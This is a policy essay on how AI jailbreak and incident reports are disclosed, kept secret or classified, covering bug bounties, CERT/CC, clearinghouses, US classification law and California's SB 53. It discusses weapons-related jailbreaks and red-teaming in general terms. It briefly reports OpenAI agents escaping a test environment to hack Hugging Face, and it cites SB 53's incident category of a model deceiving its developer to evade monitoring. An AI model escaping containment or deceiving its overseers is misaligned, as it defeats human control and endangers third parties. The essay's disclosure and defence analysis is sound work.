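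The next case was messier because two jailbreaks worked with almost identical wording on several companies' models. One affected eight services and the other seven. CERT/CC notified five companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published everything on 25 April. The first five had 50 days' notice, Meta had 38 and X had 17. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists seven companies and includes no statement from six of them. The seventh, DeepSeek, replied that this was a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in the model's architecture. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by one of the jailbreaks, although the same note names it among the affected services.

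CERT/CC also wrote that various vendors had changed their services to stop the jailbreaks, but it did not name the vendors. Leaving out the names kept attackers from learning which models were still vulnerable, but it also took the pressure off slow companies to fix theirs.

Both notes explain in a few sentences of ordinary English how the jailbreaks work. For software this would be a cautious format, because an attacker who reads a description of a flaw still has to write the code to exploit it, and CERT/CC said in 2000 that it would go on withholding such code. A description of a jailbreak leaves much less to do, because the attack is itself ordinary English. CERT/CC judged the two 2025 jailbreaks to be of low severity on their own, so the harm was probably small, but CERT/CC shouldn't use the same format for a jailbreak that reliably gets a model to give weapons advice.

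### What developers allow their testers to say

For dangerous biology, the developers' own programmes set no end date for secrecy. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that answers a set of harmful biology questions. Researchers must apply, and those accepted sign an NDA. They may say that the programme exists and that they are in it, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", the test questions or details of the classifiers. Anthropic may keep, share or publish their submissions indefinitely.

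In July, OpenAI (2026) made its own biology bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. This programme also requires participants to sign an NDA. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* described the NDA as covering all prompts, completions, findings and communications.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave call both of these CBRN programmes, but the companies' terms cover only biology, so a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons would not qualify for a bounty under either.

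The companies' general bug bounties exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems such as hijacked agents, but left jailbreaks to its private campaigns. Anthropic's main bounty policy, as of May 2026, also excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore slightly overstate the problem when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to report a CBRN jailbreak safely. But email is a weak channel for reporting a weapons jailbreak, and it's unclear whether Anthropic's promises in the policy, such as a reply within three working days, apply to findings that the policy excludes.

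Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is much more open. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say anyone can submit without an NDA, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. The channel pays nothing. They attribute the difference between the two channels to outside pressure on Anthropic to prove itself on cyber after the US government's order against Fable 5. That is plausible, but the hazards differ too. Software owners can eventually patch a flaw that a cyber jailbreak exposes, which isn't possible with a pathogen.

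Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they have. Google says such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies on the feedback buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, they found a thumbs-down with a label such as "Offensive/Unsafe", which brought no acknowledgement, and a form for reporting unlawful content, with a notice that submitting it did not guarantee action. Both let them report a particular answer but had no place to describe a jailbreak method.

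Google may well be right that nobody can fix the underlying weakness quickly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, and Anthropic did block the reported Fable 5 technique within weeks. Both can be true, since a classifier can block one class of jailbreaks while the underlying model stays as easy to jailbreak as before. But a slow fix is a reason for a longer embargo, as it is at CERT/CC, and doesn't explain why Google would not want the report.

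### Should secrecy ever end?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explains in its rules why a jailbreak should stay secret after it is fixed. Anthropic says the NDA protects "Program confidentiality", which only restates the rule. There is still a reasonable case for permanent secrecy. Most jailbreak fixes are partial, so a published prompt gives attackers a good starting point for variants. Smaller developers may never hear of the technique or may lack the staff to block it. Publishing the prompt also wouldn't help possible victims of a biological attack protect themselves, whereas software users who read an advisory can install the patch.

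How much secrecy is worth depends on how soon somebody else will find the same thing. If others independently find a jailbreak at an average rate of λ per month, the chance that nobody has found it after *t* months is

P = e^(−λt)

For an easy jailbreak, with λ = 0.1, that chance is 86% after 45 days, 30% after a year and about 3% after three years. For a hard one, with λ = 0.01, it is still 70% after three years. The rates are made up, and the formula counts a hobbyist's discovery the same as a terrorist's. Even after one other person has the prompt, publication would make it available to thousands more. Still, the figures suggest that permanent secrecy is worth far more for a technique that took months of specialist work than for one that several people could find in an afternoon.

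Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early publication could cause serious harm. They want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the flaw or a reasonable period has passed, and to tell governments and other affected developers about the flaw at any time. They don't ask for the release of harmful answers or full prompts.

The second exception seems to me the strongest part of the proposal. Under the current NDAs, a researcher who finds a jailbreak in one company's model and then sees it work on a rival's may not be free to warn the rival. That restriction leaves the rival's model vulnerable to the jailbreak and does nothing to contain the hazard.

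Their argument about general descriptions is weaker for new techniques, since a skilled jailbreaker could work from the outline. They also worry that strict terms drive people away, and quote Katie Moussouris, who reviewed the Amazon report for Anthropic, asking why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Their evidence that good testers stay away is weak, mostly complaints on the forum Hacker News. Anthropic has argued that without well-paid legitimate channels, a researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. That supports offering bounties but doesn't justify their silence clauses.

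### The clearinghouse and FLARE-AI

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think an independent clearinghouse should take over most of this. It would verify submitters' identities, take reports all year, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies simultaneously, under a limited embargo. It would also host shared data for training classifiers. When the embargo ended, it would help the researcher publish with credit, pay her from a fund financed by the developers, and release statistics on how long each developer took to fix its models.

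Longpre and Appel (2025) have already called for shared reporting infrastructure in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Myers, writing for Stanford, reported that their team was discussing a pilot Disclosure Coordination Center with partners.

A clearinghouse would have helped Barton-Cooper in October 2025, when his report of a universal jailbreak got only an automated reply. It would have known which other models to test and had more standing to press the company for a response. But developers would have to join. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some ignore reports because a written record could help people who sue them later, and a clearinghouse would create a dated one. After what happened to Fable 5, developers may also dislike the simultaneous notice to governments. Notifying developers a week before governments might persuade more of them to join, but the delay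 would be hard to defend if the jailbreak was already in use.

FLARE-AI, an open-source tool released in July 2026, provides part of the necessary infrastructure. It lets people write one report and send it to everyone who needs it. Its designers first surveyed 12 reporting systems (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *FLARE-AI*). Nine allowed public disclosure, eight coordinated with other organisations and only three allowed anonymous reports. The systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields. The designers also consulted 49 experts, among whom reporters wanted short forms and recipients wanted detail. FLARE-AI requires six fields and shows others only when they are relevant.

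*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes a reporting system that was still a demonstration at launch, when only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. Other users could download their report and send it themselves. Reports can also go to CERT/CC, where experts will review them and, if they merit action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Nvidia and a group called the Open Secure AI Alliance have drafted a separate framework for sharing findings about AI breaches, as Mboizi (2026) reported in *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents*. A few more such initiatives would leave researchers unsure again where to send their reports.

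FLARE-AI preselects recipients based on what a report describes, and these can include incident databases as well as developers. This is convenient, but it is also the tool's main risk for hazardous reports, because a tester in a hurry could send a working prompt to a body that publishes incidents. The tool's handling of child sexual abuse material is a good model for avoiding this. It asks at the first step whether a report involves such material and, if so, directs the reporter to the authorities and does not accept the material. With a similar question about weapons content, the tool could withhold the prompt and transcripts and notify recipients that they exist.

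### Where the software model fails

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) argues that machine-learning models need their own version of coordinated disclosure. Software flaws can affect several vendors, but a jailbreak can work on models that share no code, so nobody has a list of who is exposed. The first developer to finish a fix can't safely publish until the last one has, so one slow developer can delay everyone. Publishing on day 45 regardless, as CERT/CC would, punishes the slow developer but exposes the public to misuse of its unfixed model.

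It is also harder to say when a jailbreak fix is finished. A software patch usually closes a specific hole, while a new classifier blocks some percentage of attempts. If an embargo lasts until the developer has fixed the problem, the developer therefore decides when it ends. The receiving body should agree on a test in advance. For example, the reported prompt and fifty variants written by the body's staff might all have to fail on two different days.

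The software practice of publishing a flaw once a fix is available works worst for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. People run out-of-date copies of ordinary software too, but they are normally the potential victims and have good reason to update. Someone running an old copy of an open-weight model may be the attacker, and an advisory urging everyone to install the new version would show them which version to keep.

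CERT/CC tends to publish sooner when a software threat is grave, because users can defend themselves by switching off the product. When a jailbreak gives real help with a weapon, the body should instead wait longer before making the technique public, while shortening the deadline for developers.

### A schedule for the tester's report

When the tester's report arrived, A had blocked her prompt pattern, B was testing a block, and C had not replied. This schedule follows the warnings of the first three days, and its intervals are suggestions.

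| Time | What the receiving body does | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Agrees the terms with the tester and gives A, B and C the dates | Nothing |
| Day 14 | Tests the blocks at A and B with variants. If C is still silent, warns companies that build products on C's model, without the prompt | Nothing |
| Day 30 | Sends a draft notice to the tester and the developers | Nothing |
| Day 45 | Publishes the notice and adds the coded entry to its statistics | The class of outcome, how many developers it told and how many fixes passed |
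| Day 90 | If C is still silent, adds it to a list of developers with unanswered reports | C's name, but not the subject of the report |
| 30 days after the last fix passes | Publishes a fuller account | The developers' names, the date of each fix, the family of technique and the weakness |
| Every year after that | Tests the exact prompt again | The prompt, if it no longer works on any widely used model |

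The day 45 notice is deliberately vague because if it named the developers and said that one had not fixed its model, attackers could find the right one within minutes. The day 90 list replaces CERT/CC's threat to publish. It embarrasses C for not responding, and it avoids revealing a hole in C's biology safeguards as long as it also covers other reports and other companies.

C could still hold up the fuller account, and the tester's chance to publish, forever by doing nothing. So there should be a limit, say 180 days, after which she may describe the weakness and her own experience but not the family of techniques involved or C's state. This is a little riskier than silence, but I think it's worth it because a tester who can never talk about her work has good reason to post the next jailbreak online.

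Any developer could ask for one extension of 45 days if it showed the body its test results. If someone began using the pattern against real targets, the body would cut the deadline for fixes to a week and warn every large developer that day. If the prompt turned up on a public forum, the body would publish its notice at once, but without confirming that the prompt worked or saying whose model it worked on.

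Before she files, the tester needs to know that the body would ask her to give up the freedom to publish everything at any time, which CERT/CC lets reporters keep. In return, she would get fixed dates that no developer could change alone. She should also file before she applies for any bounty, because if she had already submitted the pattern under an NDA like Anthropic's, she might need the company's consent to tell the body about B and C.

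Under this schedule, the transcripts, the biology questions behind them, and the specialist's notes would never be released. The transcripts and questions stay dangerous after every fix. The notes would be easy to overlook because they look like an ordinary expert review. But they mark which of the models' answers were right, and a novice with a half-correct answer lacks the judgement to tell.

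## When should a report be classified?

Classifying an AI incident report means that a government restricts it by law to people with a security clearance. This would give the report the strongest protection available, since someone who leaks classified information can go to prison. By comparison, someone who ignores a Traffic Light Protocol label may lose access to future warnings, and a tester who breaks a bug bounty's NDA risks a lawsuit. But classification would also prevent most of the people who fix models from reading the report.

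### How classification works in the United States

The main American rules come from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with delegated authority can classify information in the first place. They must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do to national security. The expected damage determines the level: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The information must also concern a subject listed in the order, such as weapons of mass destruction or the vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security. Officials may not classify something to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment, and if they have significant doubt about the need, they should leave it unclassified.

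A reader of a classified report needs a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know, so a Top Secret clearance alone doesn't entitle her to open every Top Secret file. An agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor her for the clearance, and the background investigation often takes months. With rare exceptions, only US citizens qualify. She must also read the material in an approved room or on an approved network.

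Anyone who repeats classified information in a new document has to carry over its marking, so an incident report can become classified by accident. If an analyst adds one sentence comparing a jailbreak with a secret test result, that sentence and any document containing it are classified. Since each paragraph carries its own marking, the analyst can keep the main report unclassified by putting the comparison in a separate annex.

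The government can classify only information that it owns, produces, commissions or controls. An agency's own assessment of a jailbreak clearly qualifies. It is much less clear that an agency could classify the transcripts on a private tester's laptop.

### Restricted Data and the uncleared reporter

Nuclear weapons are the major exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy. Such data is secret from the moment it exists, without any official classifying it, unless the government has removed it from the category. The secrecy does not expire. The Energy Department issues its own clearances for this data, called Q and L.

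The courts have never settled whether this rule binds private people who work from public sources. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no clearance and pieced the design together from unclassified material and interviews. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on the question. A language model that assembles a weapon design from scattered public documents would raise the same question.

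If a tester without a clearance gets a model to produce what looks like a working design, then under the government's interpretation, Restricted Data would already be on her laptop, on the developer's servers and in any inbox she sent it to. The Act's heaviest penalties apply to people who mean to harm the United States or help another country, or have reason to believe that the data will be used that way, so she is unlikely to face them for a report made in good faith. The practical problems are worse, starting with the fact that neither she nor the receiving body can tell whether the physics is right. The Energy Department's reviewers can, but they generally can't tell an uncleared person, because confirming a secret discloses it. If the output turns out to be Restricted Data, the body may have to isolate or wipe every machine that held it.

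A reporting form should ask about nuclear weapons content before it accepts any attachment. If the reporter says there is some, the form should tell them to stop prompting the model, keep the output off email and phone a named contact at the Energy Department. The receiving body should record only the model, the date and the general subject. It should also ask the developer to lock the relevant logs without having its staff read them.

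Biology has no equivalent category. The biology answers from the three developers' models are not automatically classified when created, however dangerous they are. They would become classified only if an official with the authority to classify them did so and could show that the government controlled them.

### Restricted but unclassified

American law also has categories for information that is too sensitive to publish but that people without clearances need for their work. Three of them come from hazardous industries.

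| Category | What it covers | Who may hold it | Protection from public records requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected critical infrastructure information | Facts about the security of infrastructure such as power grids, which a company gives the government voluntarily | Officials and government contractors who need it for security work and have had training | A 2002 law exempts it from federal, state and local disclosure laws |
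| Sensitive security information | Details that would harm transport security, such as screening procedures | Airlines, airports and others whom the rules cover, if they need to know | A transport security law exempts it from federal requests |
| Safeguards information | Nuclear plants' security plans, alarm layouts and guard arrangements | People who need to know and have passed a background check, including an FBI fingerprint check | The Atomic Energy Act exempts it |

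The U.S. Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets agencies withhold classified information and anything that another statute protects. A receiving body's promise of confidentiality is not a statute, so an agency that wanted a protected category for jailbreaks would need Congress to create it.

The critical infrastructure category is the closest to usable today. CISA runs it, and a company has to ask for protection when it submits information. The government then can't use the submission to regulate the company, and nobody can use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. This would reassure any developers that avoid written records for fear of lawsuits. But the protection doesn't cover reports that a law requires, and it is a poor fit for a model's answer about a pathogen. It also lets companies tell the government about a problem while making it harder for a regulator to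 act.

The transport category shows how vague markings cause trouble. In 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sent air marshals an unmarked text message cancelling overnight missions during a hijacking alert. Robert MacLean, a marshal, told a reporter, and the agency reversed the decision after an outcry in Congress. It later fired him and ruled that the message had been sensitive security information all along. The whistleblower law doesn't protect disclosures that a statute forbids, but only a regulation had forbidden his, so the Supreme Court sided with him in 2015. The law also doesn't protect public disclosure of properly classified information, so he would probably have lost if the message had been Secret. Classifying an AI incident report therefore reduces whistleblower protection for any federal employee who thinks the public should hear about it.

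Safeguards information is probably the best model for jailbreaks that need strict handling. Private companies hold it, the vetting is lighter than for a security clearance, and the rules require electronic copies to stay on computers that outsiders can't reach through a network. Congress could pass a similar law for AI that lets developers vet their foreign engineers too.

### Executive Order 14409 and what followed

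President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, shortly before the Fable 5 dispute. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

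The order also called for a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days. Neither the clearinghouse nor the benchmark is an incident reporting system, and a report about biology would belong in neither. But the benchmark affects anyone who grades jailbreaks, because under the order some of the government's best measurements of what other models can do are secret.

The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July. Engineers from industry and government will work together to rank and fix the flaws, according to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not specified how it would protect sensitive data or which agency would run the programme from day to day. In August, ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils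 Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* described a system that checks submissions, removes duplicates and opens cases in VINCE, the coordinated disclosure platform run by CERT/CC's home institute at Carnegie Mellon. So Gold Eagle feeds an ordinary, unclassified process that ends in publication. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government's promises for it were overblown, though it could help organisations decide what to patch first. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* points out that companies thinking of joining still have to ask how the programme handles liability and confidentiality.

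By contrast, officials kept the testing framework confidential. They finished it by the beginning of August, and it was still confidential in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or even say who had taken part. The order required secrecy only for the benchmarking, so officials chose to go further when they withheld the whole framework. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents and received 132 pages in September, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The White House later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

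*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests a better division between what to publish and what to classify. Export-control rules have long published their thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified, so companies could work out their obligations without learning how the tests worked. AI capabilities are harder to quantify than key length, but the government could still publish a general description of what triggers a review.

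### What happens to CAISI's findings

In 2025 the Commerce Department gave CAISI the job of leading unclassified evaluations, and CAISI published some of them until this summer. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director told it to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. It continued testing internally. By October it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reported that CAISSI was still not publishing and had no permanent leader. Two anonymous former officials told the AP that it had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

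How CAISSI handles classified findings isn't public. The order gives the lead role to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, which need only consult the Commerce Department through CAISSI's parent institute. CAISSI has some part in the testing framework, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. If its testers found a serious flaw in a model, the wording "as appropriate" would leave officials free to tell the developer everything, a little or nothing. A receiving body that sends reports to CAISSI should get a written promise that anything CAISSI's staff learn about fixing a model will be shared with its developer.

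CAISSI's partners can still publish their findings. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that about 30 models answered roughly half the questions correctly, with the best reaching about 67%. Models also answered most of the questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous. Scale has withheld the test data, partly so that developers can't train their models to pass. Readers can therefore learn how large the problem is without getting a list of useful questions, and without anyone having to classify the results.

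The government's planned process for reporting incidents may be more secretive, because people who work in classified systems every day tend to build another one. Its designer, Emil Michael, is a defence official, and Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reported that the Director of National Intelligence leads the task force he belongs to.

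### A national-security incident regime

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a mandatory regime for the most serious incidents. Developers would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model poses no unacceptable risk of, for example, a large cyber attack. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident. If a developer has claimed that its model can't help a non-expert attack infrastructure, and then finds someone using the model to plan an attack on an electricity substation, it would have to report this whether or not the attack succeeds.

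The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovery. Ortega bases the deadline on rules in other dangerous fields. Nuclear plants must report incidents within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, and American laboratories must report within 24 hours if a genetically engineered organism escapes containment. The agency would coordinate the emergency response. Afterwards it could demand logs and access to the model to find the cause, and order every relevant developer to improve its safeguards.

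This definition is easier to apply under pressure than one that asks whether an event "could plausibly" lead to serious harm. Ortega recognises that it also gives developers an incentive to claim as little as possible, and suggests that the agency could review each case and insist on certain broad claims. The pattern that works on three developers' models would count as an incident if the developers had claimed that their safeguards resist jailbreaks. But the duty to report falls on developers, so the tester would need another way to report it, which Ortega thinks such a regime may need to provide.

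Ortega focuses more on powers and deadlines than on secrecy, but his worked example shows why secrecy would matter. An attacker uses a new jailbreak to write deceptive emails to staff at an electricity grid. The agency gets the complete log, works out which parts of the prompt defeated the safeguard, and generates more inputs that would have got past it. It then requires developers to test new models against them, so the whole industry receives a set of working jailbreaks. If the agency classified the set, only companies with cleared staff and approved computers could obey the order. An unclassified set would need at least the protection that safeguards information gets. The agency could also run the tests itself and tell each developer its score, if it had enough staff.

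### What classification gains and costs

The best argument for classification is that some reports can be understood only alongside secret information. An intelligence analyst may know that a particular group has nearly finished a weapon and is stuck on one step. A report that a model answered a question about that step might look minor to a biology specialist but be very important to the analyst. Nobody could make that connection in an unclassified system. Classified networks are also harder to break into than the CISA system that hackers breached in 2024, and their users have passed background investigations and face prosecution if they leak.

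Classification does not fully protect a report, however. An uncleared tester has not signed an agreement to protect classified information, and American prosecutors have mostly used the leak laws against people who had promised to keep secrets. Classified files can also leak. The NSA had secretly kept EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows computers, for years. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the method in April, and in May criminals used it in WannaCry, which infected hundreds of thousands of computers. An agency that also attacks foreign computers has a reason to keep a flaw secret instead of getting it fixed, and this could apply to jailbreaks of a rival country's models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems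 could attract attackers.

The main drawback of classifying a report is that it slows the fix. Some AI lab staff hold clearances. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that researchers with clearances would advise on the use of its models for nuclear security work at the US national laboratories. But the engineer who trains the classifier, or is on call when a report arrives, may not have one. If she has to wait months for a background investigation, or can't qualify because she isn't a US citizen, her employer will have to try to block the prompt without letting her read it. Asking a cleared colleague to describe it to her without revealing the classified details would be slow and would probably fail.

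Classifying a report could also keep it from allied institutes. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until American testing was finished, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. That request concerned models, not incident reports, and the institute did test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Keeping reports from the British testers would exclude some of the people most likely to understand them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the published documentation for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have reported some privately. The United States can avoid this problem by marking classified reports for release to named allies.

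Officials classify too much. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told Congress that about half of classified information might not need to be classified. Officials are rarely punished for classifying a document unnecessarily, but failing to classify a sensitive one can end a career. This tendency would be hard to correct for AI incident reports, because few outsiders could tell that a report contained nothing new.

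Some of these drawbacks would be smaller if more cleared people worked outside the agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the classified threshold and judges which models cross it. It proposes having federally funded research centres check the assessments, since they already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. One of its candidates is Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC. The institute would be a good place to handle the rare report that needs secret context, because it already deals with uncleared companies every week. The proposal accepts that the extra step would take time, but for an incident it would have to be finished within hours.

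For most reports, the receiving body should keep the prompt and the affected models unclassified and send them to developers under strict handling. A cleared analyst can separately compare the report with secret intelligence and classify only the comparison. Classifying the whole report makes sense mainly when no developer needs it to fix anything, or when the law requires it because the report contains Restricted Data.

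### Writing for readers without clearances

Intelligence agencies often divide a report with a "tear line." Sources and methods go above the line, and the conclusion goes below it in a form that people with a lower clearance, or none, may read. It helps to write the unclassified part first, because the analyst then asks what a developer has to do and puts only the remaining details above the line. Starting from the secret version and deleting things tends to produce a warning too vague to act on.

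Anthropic built a classifier to detect conversations about building nuclear weapons without its engineers needing to learn any weapon secrets. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons, first tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a classified setting. It then gave the company a list of signs that a conversation was about building a weapon, in a form its engineers could use. The engineers generated artificial conversations from the list and trained the classifier on them. Anthropic says it was about 96% accurate in early tests. This approach suits subjects where a developer can block the whole topic. It would help less with a jailbreak, because the engineers need to know how the attacker got past the safeguards.

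Nuclear operators share lessons through several channels with different rules. American plants must report many equipment failures to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which publishes the reports. Ortega cites a 2024 report about a plant whose secondary containment, a barrier that limits the release of radiation after a meltdown, was out of action for eight hours. The report names the plant and the equipment so that operators with similar equipment can check theirs.

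The operators also share more candid material privately. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, to inspect plants and circulate lessons among its members. The institute gave some of its reports to the regulator on condition that they stayed confidential. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued to see them, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could refuse. Under that ruling, an agency may withhold commercial information that a company provides voluntarily and wouldn't normally publish. The court reasoned that companies would otherwise stop sharing it. As a result, people living near the plants could not read the industry's own account of its mistakes.

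Plants handle security details as safeguards information, outside both channels. The regulator tests plants' defences with mock attacks and must by law report the results to Congress every year, in a classified version and an unclassified one. The public can find out that the exercises took place and broadly how they went, but not how mock attackers got past a particular fence.

An operator can publish the failure of a pump while withholding a gap in a fence because the two are usually separate facts. In a jailbreak report, the same few lines of text often contain both the lesson and the method of attack, so an AI receiving body would have to rewrite them before it could share anything widely.

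## What do current laws say about the secrecy of AI incident reports?

Most AI incident reports will never be classified, so ordinary reporting laws determine who can read them. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act and several Chinese regulations also require reports. The American laws exempt reports from public records requests but have few rules on how officials store them or which officials may read them. Outside China, no one appears to be required to file an incident report about a jailbreak that has harmed nobody.

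### Which incidents California's law covers

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or have started to. Its full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or injury.
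- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth kind can occur without harm. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

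SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model like the ones behind chatbots). This is a rough test of uplift, but unlike Anthropic's jailbreak scale, it doesn't take rival models' abilities into account. A weapons answer still counts if every other chatbot would give it too, but not if an obscure journal has published a similar text. The exclusion seems too generous to developers in the case of obscure texts, because finding and assembling them is much of what a model does for a novice.

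The definition was first seriously tested in summer 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state concluded that the breach did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said the governor should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. That bill would have covered some events that had harmed nobody, including a critical failure of technical controls that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. A universal jailbreak for biology might have qualified.

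OpenAI has since asked California to widen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would cover break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, but not a user who talks a model into answering a biology question.

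### What happens to a report in California

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports, but Cal OES is only required to review those from developers.

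California's SB 53 reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. It doesn't require prompts, transcripts or logs. This keeps hazardous material out of the state's files, but officials may learn too little to act on the report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that California will need to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

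Incident reports sent to Cal OES are exempt from the California Public Records Act. The exemption has three limits that matter for hazardous material:

- It lets the agency refuse a request, but public records exemptions in California generally don't forbid an agency from releasing a document if it wants to.
- It covers reports submitted to Cal OES. A developer that warns the police within 24 hours has to rely on other exemptions, such as the one for police investigations, although this is the most urgent kind of report.
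- It covers reports "of a critical safety incident". If someone reports an event that doesn't meet the definition, it is unclear whether the exemption applies.

Cal OES or the attorney general may send reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but they may still send the report. The law doesn't mention sending a redacted version instead. A state exemption from disclosure doesn't bind a federal agency, so an agency that received a report would need grounds under federal law to refuse a request for it.

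The law's list of recipients does not include other developers. If an incident at one company revealed a weakness that a rival's model shared, Cal OES would have no express power to send the rival the report. Officials could probably still give the rival a general warning, since nothing in the law forbids it.

SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send Cal OES summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The law's only need-to-know rule requires the agency to restrict reports related to internal use to staff with a specific need for them. The rule doesn't mention incidents that involve the public's use of a model, which is where most jailbreaks happen. The law requires a confidential channel only for the internal-use summaries, but Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center also directs developers and the public to a secure portal for incident reports.

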